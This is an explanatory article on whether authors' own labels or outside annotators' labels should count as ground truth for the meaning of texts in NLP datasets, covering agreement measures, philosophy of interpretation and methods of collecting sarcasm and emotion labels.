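# Author Self-Report and Outside Annotators as Ground Truth for the Meaning of Texts

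## What does a label on a text record?

In a labeled dataset, each item comes with an answer to a fixed question. For texts, the question might be whether a tweet is sarcastic, which emotion a post expresses, or whether a comment is offensive. Developers use these datasets to train software that answers the same question about new texts, and to score its answers. The labels can come from the people who wrote the texts or from other readers. The two groups often disagree about sarcasm, emotion, offense and values, and whose answer should count as correct depends on what the label is meant to record.

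### Five things behind one answer

In January 2010, when winter weather closed Robin Hood Airport in northern England, a traveler named Paul Chambers tweeted that the airport had "a week and a bit" to get itself in order, "otherwise I'm blowing the airport sky high!!" An airport manager found the tweet some days later, and police arrested Chambers. A magistrates' court convicted him of sending a menacing message, and the Crown Court judge who heard his appeal called the tweet "obviously menacing". The High Court quashed the conviction in July 2012.

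Suppose a researcher adds this tweet to a dataset under the question "Is this a threat?" The answer could record any of these:

1. What the author meant, or the intended meaning. Chambers maintained that he was joking.
2. What the words conventionally say. By the dictionary and the rules of English, the sentence is a threat with a deadline.
3. What the addressee understood, an addressee being a person to whom someone writes a text. The "you" in the tweet is the airport, but Chambers was writing for his followers, who had every reason to read it as a grumble.
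4. What an outside reader understands. The judges were outside readers, and they split: two courts found menace in the tweet and a third found none. What a given reader takes a text to convey is its perceived meaning, and a text can have as many of those as it has readers.
5. The effect on an affected party, meaning a person or group that a text is about or may harm, whether or not anyone addressed them. Here that would be the airport's staff and passengers.

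The fifth item is the text's effect on people, which is not a meaning. A joke can humiliate its target even when everyone recognizes it as a joke, and a sincere threat frightens nobody if nobody reads it. Datasets often record this effect as a property of the words, under labels such as "toxic" or "harmful". The legal term "menacing" can likewise describe either what a sentence conveys or how it affects the people who come across it.

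An author label comes from the person who wrote the text. Researchers also call it a first-party label or a self-report. An outside annotator, also called a third party or observer, is a person or model that labels a text it neither wrote nor received. Only the author can report the intended meaning firsthand. An outside annotator can try to infer it, but the resulting label records a perceived meaning, even if the dataset column is titled "author's intent".

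The wording of the question matters too. In *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts*, Buechel and Hahn (2017) give the example of the headline "Italy defeats France in World Cup Final". A journalist may write it without feeling much, while French and Italian readers will react to it very differently. They showed sentences to crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and varied only the question. One group rated the emotion "expressed by the author", another the emotion the sentence conveyed, and a third how they themselves felt after reading. All of these ratings, including those of the author's emotion, came from outsiders. For both film reviews and general English, ratings of the author's emotion were furthest from neutral and ratings of the reader's own emotion were closest.

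### How a dataset gets its labels

An annotation project begins with a scheme, which lists the permitted labels, and guidelines on when to apply each one. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends then working in cycles. A small team first tries the task on a pilot sample chosen to include difficult cases, and the managers revise the guidelines wherever people have trouble. Annotators then label the texts in batches. After each batch, someone checks the quality and, if it is too low, retrains the annotators or revises the guidelines.

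Several people usually label the same text, so the project needs a way to combine their answers into one, which is called aggregation. It may choose the label with the most votes, let an expert decide, or use a statistical model that weights each annotator by estimated reliability. Some projects skip this step and keep all the answers. Practice is looser than recommended. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. Only 22 percent of the papers with manual annotation mentioned a pilot study. Where aggregation applied, about a third of the papers used a majority vote, 14 percent relied on manual curation, and 46 percent left the method unclear.

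The label a project keeps is called the ground truth, or gold label, and developers treat it as correct when they train or score a model. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that ground truth properly means the true value of whatever the annotation is trying to measure. That value may be unknown or contested, and if anyone had it for every text, there would be no need to annotate. Projects therefore use stand-ins. In the stricter sense of the terms, a "gold" label often comes from an expert, and a "silver" label comes from a majority vote.

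Whether a label comes from the author or an outside annotator can change what a classifier predicts. In a toy example from the textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) train a classifier on five fragments of film reviews, three labeled "negative" and two labeled "positive". To score each label for a new sentence, the program multiplies the share of training reviews with that label by the frequency of each word of the sentence under that label. It first adds one to every word count so that an unseen word does not reduce the score to zero. For "predictable with no fun", the negative score is nearly twice the positive score. But suppose the person who wrote one of the negative fragments, "entirely predictable and lacks energy", was making a deadpan joke about a film they loved, and an author label recorded that. Changing that one label to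 "positive" swaps the two scores exactly, so the classifier labels "predictable with no fun" as positive.

Real training sets are far larger, and a single label rarely determines the result. But if authors and outsiders label texts differently in a systematic way, more examples won't remove the difference, and the program will reproduce it. Large language models learn mainly from unlabeled text, but developers still use labeled examples to tune and test them, so the same difference can enter at those stages.

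### Why outsiders do most of the labeling

Jurafsky and Martin define sentiment as the orientation "that a writer expresses toward some object", so the writer seems the natural person to ask about it. But Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* that research on emotion, stance and sarcasm has relied heavily on "gold standard" labels from third parties. Third-party labels are more common even for empathy, where the datasets covered by the review *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023) include 30 with third-party annotation and 13 with self-annotation.

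The main reason for using outside annotators is that the author is usually unavailable. Most text datasets start from existing material, such as old reviews or forum posts, whose writers are anonymous, unreachable or dead. Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, call outside annotation a "logistical necessity" for such text, because nobody can reconstruct the original viewpoint afterward. Even living authors take effort to recruit. Li and colleagues needed 123 social media users to obtain 729 usable posts with the authors' own emotion labels, whereas a single crowdworker can label posts by hundreds of strangers.

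Cost is the other usual explanation, and it depends on the setting. Crowdworkers are cheap and plentiful, and on many tasks their labels come close to those of experts. But when Ma and colleagues put short questions to users of a commercial chatbot just after they had typed a message, each author label cost 8 cents, compared with 17 cents for a crowdworker's and 19 cents for an expert's. The expert figure assumes a wage of 20 dollars an hour, although the experts volunteered, and none of the figures includes the cost of building the system. The lead authors also belong to the company that runs the chatbot and offers author labeling as a service. Still, the comparison suggests that author labels need not be expensive if they are collected while the author is at the keyboard, though they cannot be bought at any price for a ten-year-old forum post.

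### Comparing two sets of labels

Studies that compare authors' labels with outside annotators' labels report the difference using a few standard measures. In a hypothetical example, people label 100 messages they wrote as sarcastic or not, and an outside annotator labels the same messages without seeing their answers.

| | Author: sarcastic | Author: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: sarcastic | 15 | 10 | 25 |
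| Annotator: not sarcastic | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Treat the author labels as ground truth for the moment. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, and recall is the share of true items that the annotator finds:

precision = correctly flagged / all flagged = 15 / 25 = 0.60

recall = correctly flagged / all truly sarcastic = 15 / 20 = 0.75

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

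F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. An annotator who flagged all 100 messages would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, which gives an F1 of only 0.33.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of messages on which the two labels match, here 85 percent. That flatters the annotator, because someone who marked every message "not sarcastic" without reading it would have matched the authors on 80 percent. The problem grows as one label becomes more common. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), describe two people who each give the same label to 95 percent of items. By luck alone they would agree on 90.5 percent, so an observed agreement of 90 percent is worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

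kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement comes from the totals in the table. The annotator labels 25 percent of messages "sarcastic" and the authors label 20 percent, so two people labeling at random at those rates would both choose "sarcastic" 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of the time and "not sarcastic" 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 of the time. Chance agreement is 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. One widely used scale calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but as Klie and colleagues warn, such boundaries are arbitrary and have no theoretical foundation.

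Which answers count as correct depends on what the dataset is meant to record, not on this arithmetic. If it is meant to record how an outside reader understands the messages, the annotator's answers become the ground truth and the 15 mismatches count as the authors' errors. The same table then gives a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, with F1 and kappa unchanged.

### Agreement is not validity

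A label is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Projects rarely have author labels to test against, so they measure how far their outside annotators agree with one another and treat high agreement as a sign of quality. If a second annotator in the invented case flags exactly the same 25 messages as the first, kappa between the two is a perfect 1. Both still miss five of the authors' sarcastic messages and see sarcasm in ten where the authors intended none. A majority vote among any number of annotators like them would keep all of these errors. Artstein and Poesio compare such annotators to two witnesses to an event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong. They regard reliable labels as a precondition for valid ones. If annotators contradict each other, some of them are mistaken or the scheme does not fit the material.

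In chatbot data from Ma and colleagues, agreement among outside annotators was only a weak sign that they had matched the author. Users answered multiple-choice questions about their own feelings, each with four options, and outsiders then tried to pick the option the user had chosen. Three open-weight language models from 2024 and 2025, now well out of date, agreed with one another much more than human experts did, with a kappa of 0.36 against 0.12. Yet the models and the experts matched the authors equally often, on between 42 and 43 percent of questions, where blind guessing would give 25. On the 746 questions where all three models gave the same answer, they matched the author only about half the time. That fell to about 25 percent when all three models differed. Unanimous experts matched the author 63 percent of the time, though on just 46 questions. Disagreement could therefore help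 flag doubtful labels, but accepting every unanimous model answer would have let through hundreds of labels that contradicted the authors' own answers.

A similar caution applies to Buechel and Hahn's conclusion that asking about the author's emotion gives the best annotations. On film reviews, raters did agree more when asked this question, with an average correlation of 0.53 against roughly 0.40 for the other two questions. On general English, the best question had no statistically significant lead. But Buechel and Hahn judged quality by agreement and the spread of the ratings, and no author checked whether the raters had the emotion right.

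Several of the ten annotation researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed conceded that high agreement does not imply correct labels, yet felt they had to reach it before others would accept their data. This pressure can make labels less useful. For example, a guideline that told annotators to mark every mention of blowing something up as a threat would produce near-perfect agreement on tweets like Chambers's, but the labels would not show whether he was joking. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. It may reflect carelessness or vague instructions, which a project can fix, or differences in the annotators' own values. It may also reflect what Harvey and colleagues call impossibility, where the text does not contain enough information to determine the answer, however the guidelines are written.

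### Private states, public meaning and harm

Whether an outsider's label can be valid depends on the kind of question. Some questions concern private states that others can only infer, such as emotions, beliefs, attitudes and intentions. Whether Chambers was joking is a fact separate from the text of his tweet. He was better placed than anyone to know it, though as a defendant he also had a reason to say he was joking. An outside annotator's label is a guess at such a fact, and the natural test is the author's own report, allowing for error or dishonesty.

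Other questions concern public meaning, which is what competent readers would take the words to convey in their setting. Readers' reactions are direct evidence of public meaning, and an author who is surprised by them may have written badly. Philosophers dispute how much authority the author's intention has over public meaning. The dispute hardly matters for simple tasks such as marking the names of people and places, for which Li and colleagues consider outside annotation perfectly appropriate.

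Whether a text is harmful depends on its effect on people, and neither the author's intention nor a detached reading of the words is enough to determine that. Li and colleagues list toxicity and hate speech among the tasks that benefit from third-party views, and Ma and colleagues, who favor author labels, agree that identifying hate speech takes someone other than the author. But a third party can be either a member of the group that a slur targets or a crowdworker with no connection to that group. A majority vote among such crowdworkers measures how offensive the text looks to bystanders.

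## Does a text mean what its author meant?

An outside annotator who disagrees with the author about what a text means is wrong if the author determines the meaning, but the author may be the one who is wrong if the language or informed readers determine it. Philosophers and literary critics have argued about who or what determines meaning since the 1940s, mostly with poems and novels in mind, and not all of their arguments apply to posts and messages.

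### Speaker meaning and sentence meaning

In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher of language Grice distinguishes two uses of the verb "mean". Spots mean measles only if the patient actually has measles. But three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and half the seats are empty. Grice calls this second kind of meaning "nonnatural", and it is the kind that texts have.

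Wanting to make someone believe something is not enough to produce it. A man who leaves another person's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but he has not told the detective anything. Nor is it enough that the audience can see what he wants. Grice compares showing a husband a photograph of his wife with another man and drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would arouse suspicion even if the husband came across it by accident. The drawing will do so only if he thinks that the person who drew it is trying to inform him, and not just doodling. On Grice's account, then, a person means something by an utterance when:

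1. the person intends it to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief;
2. the person intends the audience to recognize that intention; and
3. the person intends this recognition to help bring about the effect.

This is speaker meaning. Sentence meaning is what the words conventionally mean, whoever uses them. By Chambers's account, the two differed in his tweet. Grice suggests, as a "first shot", that sentence meaning is determined by what people in general intend by a sentence. That would make speaker meaning the more basic of the two.

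The definition requires only that the speaker intend the audience to recognize her intention, so a message that everyone misunderstands still has a speaker meaning. It also excludes the speaker's further aims. If a woman tells her son that it is raining so that he will take a coat, she means only that it is raining. A label such as "trying to persuade" may therefore record the speaker's purpose rather than her meaning.

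Grice also describes how people work out what a speaker meant, which is close to what an annotator does. They presume that the speaker meant what the words normally convey unless they have a good reason, often from the context, to think otherwise. For example, they assume that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Sometimes they can ask the speaker afterward. But in a few very difficult cases, such as when a philosopher is asked to explain an unclear passage, Grice thinks the answer is "more like a decision" than a memory. An author who labels such a passage may be settling a question that was still open when they wrote the passage.

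### The case for the author

Grice explains what it is for a speaker to mean something, which leaves open whether a text means that and nothing else. The American literary critic E. D. Hirsch argued in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that it does. His definition, which Leschert (1992) quotes in *A Change of Meaning, Not a Change of Mind*, is that meaning "is what the author meant by his use of a particular sign sequence". Hirsch restates the argument in *The Aims of Interpretation* (1976), and it can be set out in steps:

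1. Readers can construe the same words in several different ways, all of them within the rules of the language.
2. So the words alone do not determine which meaning is correct.
3. That leaves what the author meant and what some reader makes of the words.
4. Readers differ, so their meanings offer no common standard by which a reading could be right or wrong.
5. Anyone who wants knowledge of what a text means needs such a standard, and should therefore try to recover the author's meaning.

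The first step is hard to deny, since three courts read one tweet in two ways. The third is more doubtful because it ignores another possible standard, which is what a suitably informed reader would conclude. The fifth applies only to people who want that kind of knowledge, as Hirsch accepts. He writes that nothing in the nature of a text forces us to choose a particular standard, and that the choice is an ethical one.

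Hirsch argues that when a text's meaning seems to change over time, only its significance has changed. Significance is the meaning considered in relation to something outside it, such as another era or a reader's values. A follower who understood that Chambers was joking and found the joke tasteless would be reporting its significance. Hirsch also limits the author's authority. In *Objective Interpretation* (1960), he restricts verbal meaning to what an author can communicate to others under the norms of the language, which excludes private associations.

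Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels, also literary critics, recognized no such limit in their essay "Against Theory" (1982). They imagine a wave that recedes from a beach and leaves the lines of a poem in the sand. They argue that if no one wrote the lines, the marks are an accident and only resemble words, so nothing has meaning unless someone intended it. They conclude that a text's meaning and its author's intention are the same thing, and that it makes no sense to ask whether one is a good guide to the other.

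As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* objects, Knapp and Michaels's example may show that marks need an author in order to mean anything, but it doesn't show that they mean whatever the author intended. Their best reply is that what the words supposedly mean by themselves is only what some other, more typical speaker would have intended by them.

### The case against the author

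The critic William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley had taken the opposite side long before, in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946). They argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. They were writing about a poem's success, though Wimsatt later said that the point also covered its meaning. Their main argument is that a critic learns nothing about a poem from evidence outside it, whether or not the poet succeeded in doing what he intended. If he succeeded, the poem shows it, and nobody needs to ask him. If he failed, letters or interviews can reveal only an intention that never took effect in the poem.

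Wimsatt and Beardsley let critics use public evidence, which includes dictionaries, grammar, literature and everything else that makes up a language and culture. A critic may also cautiously consider what a word meant to the author or the author's circle. They reject evidence about how or why the poet came to write the poem. One of their examples is a line by John Donne about the "moving of th'earth", which a scholar had taken to mean the earth's motion around the sun because Donne was interested in the new astronomy. Wimsatt and Beardsley answer that the line describes harm, fear and an event that is over, which fits an earthquake far better. They also argue that "critical inquiries are not settled by consulting the oracle", and imagine a critic who writes to T. S. Eliot to ask whether he had Donne in mind when he wrote a line about mermaids. In their view, Eliot's reply would have nothing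 to do with the poem.

An author label is like a reply from Eliot to a letter asking what he meant. When people label their own texts as they write them, their intentions are much easier to learn than a dead poet's, assuming they report them accurately. This weakens Wimsatt and Beardsley's objection that intention is unavailable, but not their objection that it is irrelevant even when the poet can tell us. However, they made an exception for practical messages, which make up most of the material in text datasets and which they wrote succeed "if and only if we correctly infer the intention". By that test, an outside annotator who takes a joking message for a sincere one has not understood it. Beardsley later argued that intention does not determine the meaning of nonfiction either.

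Hirsch's followers reject the dilemma's first step, that a successful intention is evident from the words. A text may support two readings equally well, and then the author's testimony is useful. Beardsley replied that the coherence of the whole work usually rules out all but one reading, but this is more plausible for a novel than for a nine-word post.

### Between author and text

Many philosophers now give authority both to the author's intention and to convention and context. Moderate actual intentionalists hold that a text means what its author intended if the text can support that meaning, and that convention and context determine the meaning otherwise. They require the intention to mesh with the way the work is written, because merely not contradicting the text is too weak a test. If Agatha Christie had announced that Hercule Poirot was a Martian in disguise, nothing in the novels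 would have contradicted her.

Hypothetical intentionalists hold that a text's meaning is an audience's best guess about what the author intended. For William Tolhurst, who proposed the view in 1979, this was the audience the author meant to address. But if that audience is a few friends who share a private code, the text means something only they can work out. Jerrold Levinson instead proposed an ideal audience that knows the language, the genre and the public facts about the author. On his view, Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food, is a satire because such readers would conclude that Swift intended it as one.

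The obvious objection is that a newly found diary may prove the best guess wrong. Levinson answers that the diary would correct our view of what the writer meant, but not of what the text means. Critics find it arbitrary to ignore such good evidence. Song (2025), in *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism*, defends Levinson against that charge but concedes that Levinson's view has trouble with what is true within a work of fiction. Hulbert, in *In Defence of Moderate Actual Intentionalism*, uses a new test case from contemporary art to try to refute Levinson. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, actual intentionalism remains the most popular position.

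Few annotation projects meet the conditions under which Levinson's theory could justify outside annotation. A crowdworker who sees one tweet, without the thread or the author's other posts, lacks the public context that Levinson's ideal audience has.

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin studied acts that people perform by speaking, such as warning or promising. He argued that many of them require uptake, meaning that the hearer must grasp what the speaker is doing. Someone who shouts "Look out!" at a person who cannot hear has tried to warn them and failed. Beardsley thought that a man who says "please pass me the salt" in an empty dining room only imitates a request. An author can therefore say whether they meant a text as a warning, but whether they warned anyone also depends on the addressee.

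### Three hard cases

The views differ most clearly when someone means something other than what their words usually mean. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you!" and tells Alice that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument". Mrs Malaprop, in Richard Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. A writer can also be ironic without giving readers any clue to the irony.

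| What determines meaning | Does "glory" mean an argument? | Does "epitaphs" mean epithets? | Is the text ironic? | Whose label is right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author's intention alone | Yes, if he intended it | Yes | Yes | The author's |
| The author's intention, if words and context can convey it | Only after he explains | Yes | No | The author's, unless the text cannot bear it |
| The conventions of the language | No | No | No | Any competent reader's |
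| An informed audience's best guess | Only after he explains | Yes | No | An informed reader's, even against the author's |

Humpty Dumpty insists that a word "means just what I choose it to mean", and philosophers use his name as a label for the view in the first row. A critic accused the philosopher Keith Donnellan of sharing Humpty Dumpty's theory. As Davidson recounts in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Donnellan defended the role of intention by answering that nobody can intend to achieve something by a means they expect to fail. Humpty Dumpty admits that Alice cannot know what he means until he tells her, so he could not have intended her to understand him, and in Grice's sense he did not mean "argument" by "glory". Donnellan added that if he ended his own reply with "There's glory for you", his readers would understand him because they had just read the discussion. Similarly, members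 of a group chat understand an in-joke that an outside annotator who goes by the dictionary gets wrong.

Mrs Malaprop is a harder case for the view that convention determines meaning, since people understand her although she breaks the rules without knowing it. According to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, a hearer arrives with a "prior theory", a set of expectations about what this speaker's words will mean. When the words make no sense on that theory, the hearer uses the situation and similar-sounding words to form a "passing theory" for this one utterance. Communication succeeds if the speaker intended the hearer to use that passing theory. Davidson concludes that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is a set of shared rules that people learn in advance and then apply.

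Defenders of convention can reply that "epitaph" still means an inscription on a tomb, which is how the audience knows that Mrs Malaprop has blundered. Davidson grants that she has, but finds this sort of error "not philosophically interesting". His argument is effective against guidelines that tell annotators to label only the conventional meaning of the words, because these would treat every slip or typing error as a different message. But Davidson also holds that speakers can be wrong about what their own words mean, because that meaning depends partly on the clues they have given.

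In 1702 Daniel Defoe published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, an anonymous pamphlet that called for harsh measures against Protestants outside the Church of England. Defoe was a Dissenter himself and was mocking people who made such demands, but many readers took the pamphlet as sincere. Hirsch argued against Beardsley that only Defoe's intention could make the pamphlet ironic. Beardsley replied that irony must at least be possible to understand, and that if an author cannot imagine anyone noticing it, there is no reason to call the work ironic.

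Defoe's pamphlet passes Beardsley's test because readers who learned who had written it could see that it was ironic. Intentionalists disagree about a post that gives no clue to its irony. Knapp and Michaels would call it ironic because its author meant it to be. Hirsch limits verbal meaning to what readers could recover, so he would treat the irony as a private association. The post also fails Grice's definition if its author never expected anyone to notice the irony. An author who labels such a post "sarcastic" may be reporting a real attitude that the post does not express.

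### What labels cannot settle

Labels can show how often readers recover what authors meant, and whether more context helps them, but none of these philosophical positions depends on those results. Suppose an author labels a post sarcastic, and a thousand well-informed readers who have seen the full thread call it sincere. Knapp and Michaels would say that all thousand readers misread the post. Levinson would say that the author meant to be sarcastic but wrote a sincere post. They would agree on every fact about the case, so more labels would not resolve their disagreement.

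Levinson's answer about the diary narrows the disagreement. He accepts that there is a fact about what the writer meant, and denies only that this is what the text means. People building a dataset can record either one, or both in separate columns, without deciding which to call "meaning". They still have to choose whose meaning to pursue, which Hirsch considered an ethical choice. For example, a counselor reading a message to a crisis line needs to know what the writer meant, even if many other readers would have understood it differently.

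## How are labels collected from authors?

Author labels rely on evidence from the writer about what they meant. For sarcasm, the easiest evidence to collect is a tag the writer already put on the post. Researchers have also used explanations people gave later in a conversation, asked people to submit and label their old posts, had them write new texts for a study, and questioned them seconds after they typed a message. These methods are listed roughly from least to most direct. Each makes some texts and authors easier to include than others, so accurate author labels can still give a distorted picture of how people write.

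### Tags

Some people mark sarcasm by ending a tweet with "#sarcasm" or a Reddit comment with "/s". A researcher can search for posts that end in such a tag, delete the tag, and label the remaining text "sarcastic". Posts without a tag serve as the non-sarcastic examples. This is a form of distant supervision, which means labeling data automatically by a rough sign instead of reading it. The method takes very little work. In *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017) used it to find 1.3 million sarcastic comments among 533 million on Reddit.

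The researchers kept only comments by people who had already used "/s", since people who don't know the convention leave all their sarcasm untagged. They also dropped replies to sarcastic comments, because people often join in the joke without adding a tag. Then they checked 500 tagged and 500 untagged comments by hand. The "/s" did not mark sarcasm in 1 percent of the tagged comments, and 2 percent of the untagged ones seemed clearly sarcastic. Because only 0.25 percent of the comments carry a tag, this implies about eight unmarked sarcastic comments for every marked one. *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) estimates that the tags catch about 11 percent of sarcasm. The estimate is rough because it depends on ten comments that seemed sarcastic to the checkers, who were outside readers themselves.

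The ninth of sarcastic comments that authors tag probably differs from the rest, because authors have no reason to tag a remark that they expect everyone to get. Bamman and Smith (2015), in *Contextualized Sarcasm Detection on Twitter*, compared 9,767 replies that ended in a sarcasm tag with the same number of ordinary replies. Earlier surveys had found that people are more often sarcastic with those they know well, but the tagged replies were more likely when the two people had never mentioned each other, when they lived in different time zones, and when the recipient was a celebrity with many followers. Bamman and Smith conclude that authors add the tag when they cannot count on being understood, and that studying the unmarked sarcasm between friends will require another source of labels. However, their ordinary replies came from people who had not used the tags at all, so part of the contrast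 may be between people who use tags and people who don't.

Hew, Tarighat and colleagues (2024) found in *Examining structural and semantic predictors of announced sarcasm on r/AskReddit* that comments on a general question-and-answer forum were more likely to carry "/s" if they touched on politics, religion or race. The odds of a tag roughly doubled when a comment, or the one it answered, contained a word related to race. Hew and colleagues suggest that people announce their sarcasm where a literal reading would damage their standing. That is plausible, but they compared tagged comments with comments they took to be sincere, not with untagged sarcasm, so people may instead be sarcastic more often about race and politics.

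### Tagged tweets that annotators called sincere

Since a tag comes from the author, it offers a cheap way to check outside annotators. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, tried this on the Riloff dataset, a collection from 2013 in which half of the 3,200 tweets had carried "#sarcasm" or "#sarcastic". The annotators had read the tweets with those tags removed. Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve 1,832 of them:

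| | Had a sarcasm tag | Had no tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: sarcastic | 345 | 26 | 371 |
| Annotators: not sarcastic | 486 | 975 | 1,461 |
| Total | 831 | 1,001 | 1,832 |

Of the 831 tweets that had carried a tag, the annotators labeled 486, or 58 percent, non-sarcastic. If the tag is treated as the author's label, kappa between authors and annotators is 0.41. The annotators agreed more with each other. On a sample of 200 tweets that all three had labeled, kappa between any two of them was at least 0.80. They read the tweets in a similar way, and their reading often differed from the tag.

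Oprea and Magdy take this as a reason to doubt that annotators can capture what authors intend. The annotators may have missed a good deal of sarcasm, because they saw each tweet without the conversation around it and were instructed to choose "not sarcastic" when they couldn't tell from the tweet alone. But some of the tags may also have been misleading. A person can write "#sarcasm annoys me!" and mean it, or tag a tweet whose sarcastic part is on a linked page.

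It is also possible that nobody made a mistake. Suppose someone tweets "What a dull match" after a thrilling final and adds "#sarcasm". Any reader who sees the tag can work out that the match was exciting, but an annotator who sees the tweet without it reads an ordinary complaint and can reasonably label it "not sarcastic". The author and the annotator have then labeled two different texts. If Bamman and Smith are right about when people use tags, this should happen often, because deleting the tag removes the clue that the author thought readers would need. The counts in the table cannot show how many of the 486 tweets each explanation accounts for, because someone would have had to ask the authors to find out.

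In *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) looked for indirect evidence in 701 of the same tweets. They trained programs on only the author's earlier posts, without the tweet itself. The programs reached F1 scores of 0.46 to 0.55 when predicting the annotators' labels and 0.77 to 0.83 when predicting the tags. Oprea and Magdy infer that an author's history reveals sarcastic intention but not how outsiders will react. However, much of the gap may be due to how often each label occurs, since 58 percent of these tweets were tagged as sarcastic but the annotators called only 27 percent sarcastic. A program that called every tweet sarcastic, regardless of author, would score about 0.73 against the tags and 0.43 against the annotators' labels.

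### Explanations later in the conversation

An author adds a tag to prevent a misunderstanding. Shmueli, Ku and Ray (2020), in *Reactive Supervision*, looked for what people write after one has happened. Their program works in four steps:

1. It searches Twitter for replies that contain the phrase "being sarcastic".
2. It checks the pronoun. "I was being sarcastic" is about the writer's own tweet, while "she was being sarcastic" reports how another person read somebody's tweet.
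3. It follows the conversation back to the first tweet.
4. If the person who wrote "I was being sarcastic" had posted exactly one earlier tweet in the conversation, it labels that tweet as sarcastic. If they had posted several, it discards the conversation, because it cannot tell which one they meant.

Over 48 days in late 2019, the program collected 65,000 such replies. It discarded 77 percent because it could not classify them reliably, and ended with 15,000 sarcastic tweets. For 10,300 of these, the label comes from the author's own statement. The other 4,700 are labeled as perceived sarcasm, meaning that at least one reader thought the author was being sarcastic.

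People rarely say they were being sarcastic unless somebody has taken them literally. For 9,065 of the 10,300 author-labeled tweets, the dataset includes a reply that, judging by its place in the conversation, came from someone who had missed the sarcasm. Searching for these explanations therefore favors sarcasm that people missed, whereas tags favor sarcasm that the author feared people would miss. A person whose sincere remark has gone down badly may also call it sarcastic to escape blame, and a search program cannot detect when this has happened.

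Shmueli and colleagues inspected 200 tweets of each kind and judged at least 97 percent of the labels correct. Plepi, Buski and Flek (2023), in *Personalized Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Detection on Twitter*, found a much higher error rate when they applied the same four steps to 500 new replies. The steps retained 45 replies, 21 of which did not call anything sarcastic. Some came from people who were unsure, such as one who wrote "I can't tell if you are being sarcastic". After adding a filter for such phrases, Plepi and colleagues retained 115 replies, of which only six were wrong, and they then built a new dataset with 12,574 author-labeled tweets. Their check is small. Doubts like the one quoted concern somebody else's tweet, so they probably affect the labels for perceived sarcasm more than those from authors. Both teams checked whether the replies called a tweet sarcastic, but could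 not check whether the replies were right.

### Old posts and posts written to order

For their own dataset, also called iSarcasm, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to send links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets from their own accounts. Each user also explained in full sentences why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic, and rewrote it to say the same thing sincerely. One user's tweet thanked a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The user explained that the writer had berated them there, which no stranger could have learned from the tweet.

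Requiring people to explain why their tweet is sarcastic makes them less likely to label it carelessly. Oprea and Magdy also rejected tweets less than 48 hours old, so that people could not post something just for the survey, and responses completed in under three minutes. A trained linguist then read every explanation and removed tweets whose explanations were unclear or unconvincing. Of 1,236 sarcastic tweets, 777 remained. These checks are sensible, but they let an outsider discard an author's label, and they favor sarcasm that its author can explain to a stranger. The survey also fixed the ratio at one sarcastic tweet to three others, so the dataset cannot be used to estimate how common sarcasm is.

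Recruiting was difficult. One crowdsourcing site yielded no usable responses, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk stopped the survey because its rules forbid asking workers for links to their personal tweets. A project can avoid both the privacy problem and the search through old posts by asking people to write something new. Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Donate or Create?*, tested what difference this makes. They paid people in the United Kingdom and Ireland to provide social media posts with text and a picture, in one of three ways:

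- Some searched their accounts for posts about an event that had made them feel a given emotion, such as disgust.
- Some submitted their five most recent posts and marked every emotion that the event behind each one had caused.
- Some recalled an event that had made them feel a given emotion and wrote a new post about it, with a picture from a stock collection.

The most recent posts come closest to what people ordinarily publish. Joy was the strongest emotion in 79 percent of these 199 posts, and only four were mainly about fear. Asking people for a post about a particular emotion fills such gaps, but they may submit one that is mostly about something else, because most of the recent posts that authors had marked with anger, fear, disgust or surprise also carried a second emotion.

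People were also more likely to decline once they learned they would have to share real posts, and those who declined often mentioned privacy. Real posts therefore come from people relatively comfortable sharing them with researchers. Those who wrote new posts were older and less likely to be students.

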